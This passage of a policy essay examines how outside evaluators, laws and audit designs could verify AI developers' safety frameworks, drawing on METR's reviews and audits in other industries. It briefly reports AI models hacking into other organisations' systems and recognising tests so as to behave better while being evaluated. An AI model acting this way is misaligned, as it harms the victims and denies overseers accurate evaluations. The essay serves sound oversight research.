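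The public statement was accurate about that indicator, since 1.97 is less than 2, but a reader of the public report could not have known how close the judgment was. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

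METR also made its own estimate. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on it for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment from Anthropic for this work.

| How METR estimated the change in pace | Result, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
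|---|---|
| Anthropic's combined score from many tests | 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same score, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times as fast |
| METR's overall judgement | About twice as fast, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

These figures measure how fast the models improve, whatever the cause. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the recent acceleration, but was very unsure about that too. The range is so wide that a company that wants a number below two can probably find a reasonable method that produces it. An outsider who tries several methods makes it harder to hide that the company chose its method for the result, but can't remove the uncertainty.

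Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a sensible worry, because a detailed account of how a company speeds up its research would help its rivals do the same.

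METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to tell readers where those conclusions depended on redacted evidence. It also listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss. This is much better than editing the report without telling readers. But METR admits that much of the redacted evidence could support more than one interpretation, so the public has to trust its judgement on the points where experts might disagree. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's interpretation without publishing any secrets.

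### Doubts about METR as a check

SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it lacks independence, staff and authority. Gyges was writing in September 2026, before Anthropic had announced the terms of METR's access.

The charge that METR lacks independence starts with ties it has disclosed itself. Some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that accountants face much stricter rules about personal relationships with the people they audit. METR's published criticisms suggest that these ties have not silenced it, but it agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion about risk in May, October and November. Anthropic may have been right each time, and three cases are too few to tell whether METR would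 say so if Anthropic were wrong.

The staffing objection is easier to assess. METR's study of Anthropic's research took about 28 person-weeks. Inspecting one nuclear plant takes about 80, with about 20 people working for four weeks. METR's question was narrower, but an AI company changes faster than a nuclear plant.

Outside evaluators' lack of authority is the hardest problem to fix. When Amodei promised embedded evaluators in September, he cited the precedent of supervisors who work inside banks. Those supervisors can order a bank to change, but METR can only publish its findings, and it has access because Anthropic chose to grant it. The right to publish without a veto still gives an evaluator some leverage, since a company that shut out its evaluator after a harsh report would draw attention to the report.

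Publishing a criticism also doesn't ensure that the company will act on it. After METR's review in May, Anthropic was expected to correct the February report, which suggests that it took the criticism seriously, but correcting a document is much easier than delaying a model. The New York Times reported in September that OpenAI executives had ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of the company's models months before the attack on Hugging Face. According to Duball's summary of the report, the executives wanted faster testing, and the testing went ahead without appropriate security checks. The staff's warnings stayed inside the company, so executives might have found it harder to ignore an evaluator with a right to publish.

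### What the law requires

Three laws apply to the largest developers or soon will. They require companies to disclose a lot but rely much less on outside verification.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Outside audit of compliance with the safety framework | Not required | Not required | Not required, but the code normally requires outside evaluation of the riskiest models |
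| Who can check | State attorney general | New state office and attorney general | European Commission's AI Office |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | 3 percent of worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California law requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office. They must also explain how they use outside assessors, but they don't have to hire an auditor to check their compliance. The law forbids materially false statements about compliance and protects employees who report certain dangers. In practice, the attorney general has to learn about a violation from a whistleblower, a watchdog or the company's own documents. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, began after a watchdog read OpenAI's published report.

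The maximum fine for one violation is tiny for these companies. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors in September 2026, which is 30,000 times that amount. A lawsuit could still hurt a company's reputation or reveal embarrassing documents, and those risks probably deter it more than the fine does.

New York's law is similar to California's but creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. It also gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally gives them 15 days. The office could learn enough to question what companies report about themselves, but the law does not require it to audit every company.

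The European Union has the strongest powers. Its Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Companies that sign agree to have independent outsiders evaluate models that could pose risks to society as a whole. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they can't find a qualified evaluator. Each company also assesses whether it has followed its own framework and gives the result to the AI Office.

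The AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. The largest fine for a company with yearly sales of €20 billion would be €600 million. But the office starts from the company's own assessment and must decide when to look further. Meta refused to sign the code, though it must still obey the Act.

Courts offer another check. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack. Alex Pascal, who runs a research centre on technology and society at Harvard, argues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies will reduce the risks. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over records that it would not show a voluntary auditor. But lawsuits usually come after someone has been harmed, which is too late for the disasters that safety frameworks are meant to prevent.

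### Proposals for stronger audits

The compliance review proposed by Homewood and co-authors is the most direct remedy for disputes about safety frameworks. Suppose a framework requires a company to write a report on its safeguards before many employees use a new model. The reviewer would ask when employees got access and when the report was written, interview the people involved, and decide whether the company had followed its rule. If the rule's wording were unclear, the reviewer would also have to decide what it meant.

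Homewood and co-authors discuss who might conduct a review, what reviewers should see and how much they should publish, and offer minimal, more ambitious and comprehensive versions. They acknowledge that a review could leak secrets, cost money and damage a company's reputation. The risk to reputation is partly intended, because a review that could never embarrass a company would give it little reason to comply. A reviewer could limit the damage by giving the company time to fix a minor breach before publishing.

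In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, and his co-authors propose four assurance levels to make clear how much an audit can prove. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular AI systems. The highest is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The paper suggests that the leading developers aim for the second level soon, because the higher levels need methods that auditors do not yet have.

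The levels would help readers compare audits that now sound alike. METR's October review relied on one document written by the company, while its November assessment drew on interviews and internal data, yet newspapers could describe both as independent reviews. But a label would not guarantee a good audit, and companies might choose the cheapest audit that sounds respectable.

Gomez and co-authors examine how an AI developer could set up an internal audit function, including which controls it should cover, how often it should check them, how much secret information it should see, and whether to use employees or hired specialists. Since internal auditors depend on the company for their jobs, the board has to protect them from the executives whose work they criticise. The accord calls for an internal checking team but contains little about how to protect it.

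An industry standards body could give these auditors clear, common standards to test against. The signatories of the accord have agreed to meet regularly to set standards and share good practice, which could be a first step. Each company now writes its own framework, so a careless company with weak rules could do better in an audit than a careful company with strict ones. Common standards would make the results comparable, but they could also be set at whatever level the least careful member will accept, as happened with safety standards in the oil industry.

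In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the largest developers. The law would let the government block a risky training run and would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

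This would give the evaluators' findings legal consequences. A company is currently free to ignore a warning that METR publishes, but under this plan the government could act on it. A fixed waiting period would also give evaluators time to work before the company depended on the new model. That period might be too short, since METR's study of Anthropic's research took eleven weeks and covered only one question.

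Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). He was accusing the leading companies of seeking rules that would protect them from competitors. Anthropic could afford evaluators more easily than a small rival. A law that applied only to the most capable models would reduce this problem, though it would not help a new company about to catch up.

### The case for leaving methods to developers

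When Trump announced the accord, he gave reporters a reason for self-policing: it is "very hard" for an outsider to get into these models because they are so complex. METR's work suggests that outsiders can do it if a company gives them enough access, but also shows how much they depend on the company's staff to explain what they see.

A stronger argument is that AI changes too fast for detailed rules. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the principles and legislative proposals in an earlier House task force report had been "rendered obsolete". OpenAI decided to rewrite its own framework after its models learned to hack without human direction. If a law had required the old tests, companies might now be spending time on tests that their models pass easily, or training models to pass them without making the models safer.

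Developers also disagree about which methods work, and it's useful for them to try different ones. If a regulator required everyone to use the same test, it would lose the chance to discover a better one, and any flaw in the test would affect every company.

Outside checks also carry a security risk. In 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and had later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. But a group that holds secrets from several AI companies is an attractive target, and a small non-profit may find it harder than a large company to defend against a government's hackers.

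These are good reasons to let developers choose their methods, but weaker reasons to let them alone judge the results. Anthropic designed the staff survey in its February report, but METR still found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". A rule could let the company choose its tests but require it to show an evaluator the raw results, including those from tests it decided not to publish.

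## Which verification designs worked and how far they carry over to AI

One possible verification design lets developers choose their tests but requires them to show outsiders the raw results. Other industries have tried many others, and the evidence on them ranges from a randomised experiment to the history of a single organisation.

### The older cases side by side

| Case | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | Does anyone re-check the checker? | Can anyone measure the truth? | What follows a bad finding | Evidence and result |
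|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat factories, old rules | Factory | Factory | No | Yes | Little, unless pollution is extreme | Experiment: auditors reported about a third of violations |
| Gujarat factories, new rules | Random draw | Central fund | Yes, unannounced | Yes | Little, unless pollution is extreme | Experiment: false passes fell by about 80% |
| Norwegian importers | Regulator, or no checker | Regulator, for inspections | No | Partly | Usually a warning first | Experiment: 54% of inspections found violations, but only 30% of self-audits |
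| Chinese air monitors | Central government | Government | Alerts compare nearby stations | Yes | Officials may miss promotion | Natural comparison: reported pollution jumped after automation |
| German banks' default estimates | Supervisor approves the bank's model | Bank runs the model | Not studied | Yes, from defaults | Bank needs more capital | Natural comparison: estimates were a third too low where they set capital |
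| Italian bank inspections | Central bank | Central bank | Not studied | Partly, from loan files | Bank must reclassify loans | Natural comparison: reported bad loans rose by 3.6% |
| US accounting controls | Company's board | Company | Yes, by a regulator | Partly, from later corrections | Companies that gave warning fared worse | Natural comparison: auditors became stricter after critical inspections |
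| US environmental confessions | No checker | Nobody | Rare inspections | Sometimes | Smaller penalty | Natural comparison: over 90% of confessed violations were paperwork |
| Chemical industry's early code | No checker | Nobody | No | Partly, from emissions | No expulsions | Natural comparison: no sign of lower pollution |
| US nuclear operators | Industry institute | Industry | A government regulator also oversees plants | Partly | Peer pressure, higher premiums | Case history: plants improved, but the cause is uncertain |
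| AI developers in 2026 | Developer | Developer or donors | No | Seldom | Mostly bad publicity | Case history: outsiders found errors and weak arguments |

Gujarat provides the best evidence, but its new rules changed several features at once. The other cases help a little to separate their effects. US auditors became stricter after inspectors criticized their work, even though clients still chose and paid them, so re-checking seems to help without the other changes. Audits of working conditions in supplier factories suggest that who pays the auditor may matter less than who chooses the auditor.

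Penalties can improve behaviour or encourage concealment. German banks gave low estimates of risk where an honest figure would have required them to hold more capital, while the dirtiest factories in Gujarat cut their pollution once they could no longer count on a favourable audit report. Harsh penalties are therefore safer when the organisation facing them does not control the measurement. A developer's promise to pause AI development lacks this safeguard if the developer alone decides whether its model has crossed the threshold.

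### Repeating a test when there is no smokestack

A second team can check a chimney's emissions by measuring them again. Nobody can do the same for the chance that an AI model will help someone build a weapon, and outsiders often can't even repeat a developer's tests. After three developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, Holz wrote in *Who checks what AI can do?* that nobody outside those companies could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened. This is slightly overstated, because Hugging Face noticed the attack on its own systems, but it is probably true of incidents with no outside victim.

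However, much of a safety framework consists of promises about what the company will do, and keeping them should leave records. If a developer promised to run a certain test before release, a reviewer can check whether it did. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) treats tests, thresholds and grading rules as evidence of compliance that auditors should be able to examine.

A model is in one respect easier to re-check than a factory's emissions. Emissions can change between two measurements, but a developer can keep an exact copy of a model, so a second party can run the same test on it months later. If the model's answers vary between runs, the second party can repeat the test and average the results. Trials with human volunteers, such as those testing whether a model helps beginners with laboratory work, would be much harder to repeat.

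Repeating a test shows whether the reported score was right, but the test itself may be a poor measure of danger. OpenAI used substitutes for a test of long-range autonomy, and its scores on them could all be accurate while its conclusion about autonomy was wrong. Reviewers therefore also need to examine the company's argument, as METR did with Anthropic's risk reports. Apollo Research (2026) adds that models can sometimes recognise a test and behave better during it, so repeating the test may reproduce a false result. Reviewers can compare the results with records of ordinary use, though these records reveal a problem only after it has occurred.

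Companies have mostly promised outsiders access, which Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) distinguishes from evidence. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, and that auditors mainly need to talk to people. Even with staff-level access, an evaluator still has to pick a claim and look for a record that could prove it wrong. Readers of the report need to know which claims the evaluator tested and how.

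### Developers who write their own rules

Unlike factories in Gujarat, whose smoke limits were set by law, AI developers write their own limits and can change them, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause. If a company weakens a promise and then keeps the weaker version, an accurate audit would still find that it complied.

A reviewer can partly solve this by judging each decision against the version of the framework that applied on that day, and by publishing what the company has changed since. A law could also apply changes to the framework only to models whose training begins after the change. A company could then still correct a bad rule, but could not rewrite a rule to allow an upcoming release that would otherwise violate it.

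*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes four levels of audit, would have auditors also judge companies against the law and the industry's best practice. This would expose a framework that is easy to satisfy, but it would also give auditors more discretion, because the industry has not yet agreed on best practice.

Banks also wrote their own risk models, and researchers learned a lot by comparing different banks' estimates for the same borrower. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes a similar comparison for AI, in which an outside auditor would run a test with both the company's own set-up and a standard one, and publish both scores. Readers would then notice if a company's set-up kept making its models look less dangerous than the standard one did.

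None of these designs helps when a promise is too vague to check, such as a promise to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. A reviewer could publish the number of vague promises in each framework, which might shame companies into making clearer ones but might also lead them to make fewer promises overall.

### Few auditors and close ties

Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the team that built the model. Such people are scarce, and many own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues warn that excluding all shareholders could leave too few auditors, so they would bar only lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit and make the rest disclose theirs. Demand for auditors may soon grow, because California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all.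 No pressure* (2026).

The field is so small that evaluators often know the people they assess. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. For example, one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. A spokesperson said Christiano joined after METR had finished the investigation.

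The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has written a standard for independence. The blog post *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds large gaps in it. The standard checks whether evaluators currently work for the company they assess, so it misses people who left last month or have a job offer from the company. By contrast, the scientific journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests over the previous four years.

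Bak-Coleman gives two recent examples. One of the evaluators in METR's November study of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic, though METR disclosed this itself. Anthropic has also invested in Goodfire, which now assesses OpenAI. If Anthropic still owns that stake, it could bias Goodfire against OpenAI.

Donors can also create conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman argued in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) that many evaluators have grown with money from effective altruism, a movement whose donors often worry about AI disasters. Some donors may want evaluators to find danger, while others may have money in AI companies.

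These examples show that the conflicts exist, but not that they changed any finding. In Gujarat, the same audit firms reported more violations at factories under the new rules than at those under the old ones, so the reports depended on the rules as well as on who did the audit. Choosing evaluators at random would stop a company from picking the most lenient one, even if only four were qualified. Brundage and colleagues also propose waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit work, which would weaken the ties but make the shortage of evaluators worse.

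The nuclear industry found enough inspectors partly by borrowing staff from other operators. AI companies compete more fiercely and have more secrets to protect, but OpenAI and Anthropic have already assessed the safety of each other's systems. Ordinary auditors without AI expertise could also check whether a test took place before a release or whether the right person approved it.

### Audits that go out of date

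Developers change their models so often that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as Brundage and colleagues warn.

Testing only the finished model can also be too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test just before release could not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo works as an embedded assessor, so it has an interest in this argument, but the incident did involve an unreleased model.

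Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing the parts of an AI company that change slowly, such as management and security, once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would monitor the parts that change daily. Each conclusion would list the conditions it depends on and lapse when they no longer held.

Automated air monitoring worked well in Chinese cities, where officials could no longer edit the readings. But an air monitor's reading has a clear meaning, and AI companies have no single number that measures danger.

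A finding about past conduct also stays useful. Replacing a model doesn't change whether the company ran its promised tests before releasing that model in February. If a fifth of the company's claims about last year's models were wrong, readers have good reason to doubt its claims about this year's.

### What a bad finding costs a developer

Outside evaluators have found many problems, but the effects of their findings are hard to trace. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, searched for company responses to findings from March 2023 to August 2026. It found no specific and proportionate response on the public record for 154 of 179 findings of significant risk (86 percent). Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in the study, but took binding action in only one case.

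The study counted a response only if the company publicly linked it to the finding. Some companies probably fixed problems quietly, so the 86 percent figure overstates how often companies did nothing. But outsiders can't check whether a fix works if they can't see it.

California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation adds little pressure. Suppose a developer is about to release a model and realises that it has skipped a promised test. It can admit this, run the test and release the model two weeks late, which would cost it $20 million in profit, or it can keep quiet and risk the fine.

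The earlier inequality, r ≤ pF, compares the reduced penalty with the expected fine. A developer that confesses here also gives up the gain from early release, G, so confession pays only if

r + G ≤ pF.

Even if the state forgives the whole fine for a confession, confessing costs the company $20 million and silence costs at most $1 million, so the company would gain from silence even if it were certain to get caught. With a 10 percent chance of getting caught, the fine would have to be more than $200 million for confessing to cost less.

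California could instead copy EPA and take back the profit from any company that breaks the rule, whether or not it confesses. A company that confessed after an early release would then pay $20 million, and one that got caught would pay $21 million. Confessing would cost less on average than staying silent only if the chance of getting caught were above 20/21, or about 95 percent.

Larger fines would change the result. The EU's maximum fine for a company with yearly sales of €20 billion is €600 million, which would outweigh a gain of €20 million if the chance of getting caught were above about 3 percent. Lost customers and lawsuits can also cost far more than California's fine. If getting caught cost the company another $200 million in lost business, a 10 percent chance of it would be just enough to make honesty more profitable. All of these deterrents depend on someone discovering the violation.

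### The accord's four layers

Mascellino's account of the White House accord does not mention random assignment of auditors, unannounced checks or a second party to test the auditors' work.

The first layer, internal controls, is itself what needs to be verified. Requiring companies to examine their own controls may still help, as it seems to have done for Norwegian importers and small US companies. But companies will set the minimum standards for these controls themselves.

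The accord's internal teams resemble a company's internal audit staff. But at audited US companies, outside auditors found most of the control flaws that remained at year-end. Audit firms also often inspected their own work in predictable ways. The accord's internal teams could avoid this by choosing at random what to check and giving no notice.

The outside auditor is the layer most like the Gujarat audits. The company chooses the auditor, as companies did under Gujarat's old rules. Those rules were stricter on paper than the accord, yet auditors still missed most violations.

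Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't specify who may audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could therefore audit controls that it helped to design. These gaps are real, although Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter requirements.

OpenAI says its agreements with four assessors fulfil its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds this plausible but notes that the agreements don't provide the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. A company can apparently satisfy the accord without giving assessors that level of access.

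The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would fill some of the gaps. It says evaluators should accept no payment that depends on their findings and should keep their funding even if their report is unflattering. It also says they should be able to publish their findings and speak directly to the company's board. These terms would protect an honest evaluator but would not stop a company from choosing a lenient one.

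A board committee can make managers respond to findings, many of which get no visible response. But a committee does not guarantee a reliable audit. US listed companies already have such committees, and their auditors still passed the controls of most companies whose accounts were wrong.

The accord also doesn't require companies to show each other their results, a practice that is the main source of peer pressure in the nuclear industry. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly, so they could add this requirement without a new law. They could also pay auditors from a common fund and assign them at random, as in Gujarat. Antitrust lawyers would probably want to review both plans first.

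### A back-check for a safety framework

Gujarat's back-checks could work for AI as follows.

1. Before each release, the developer gives an outside body a list of every test it says it has run and every safeguard it says is working. Each entry names the version of the model, the date, the settings and the result.
2. The outside body draws a random sample after it has received the list, so the developer can't prepare only the entries that someone will check.
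3. A second party, which the developer did not choose, repeats the sampled tests on a saved copy of the model. It tries to get past the sampled safeguards. If the developer says an alarm halts a dangerous process, the second party sets off the alarm.
4. It compares the results, using a margin of error that everyone agreed beforehand. If the developer refuses access without a good reason, the claim counts as wrong.
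5. It publishes the share of claims that were wrong and how many of the errors made the model look safer. Details that could help attackers or competitors stay confidential.

Suppose a developer lists 200 claims and the second party checks 40 at random. If 20 of the 200 are false, the sample has less than a 1 percent chance of missing them all. But if only one is false, the sample has an 80 percent chance of missing it, and that claim might concern the most dangerous ability. The second party should therefore check the few most important claims every time, sample the rest, and publish the two sets of results separately.

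The published figure would be a false-assurance rate. It would not cover anything the developer had left off the list, such as a promised test it never ran. To find omissions, the second party could compare the list with the framework and examine a random sample of the developer's internal logs.

The developer could also hand over a different model from the one it releases. A digital fingerprint of the model, taken at release, would make that harder. On secure computers, the second party could run tests without copying the model and without the developer watching. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried such a system, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

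Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a comparable audit would cost perhaps $1 million or more. The auditors would spend months gathering direct evidence, and might conclude that they had reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release rule. The largest developers can easily afford this. Smaller ones could pay less if the second party checked fewer claims, but the estimated error rate would then be less precise.
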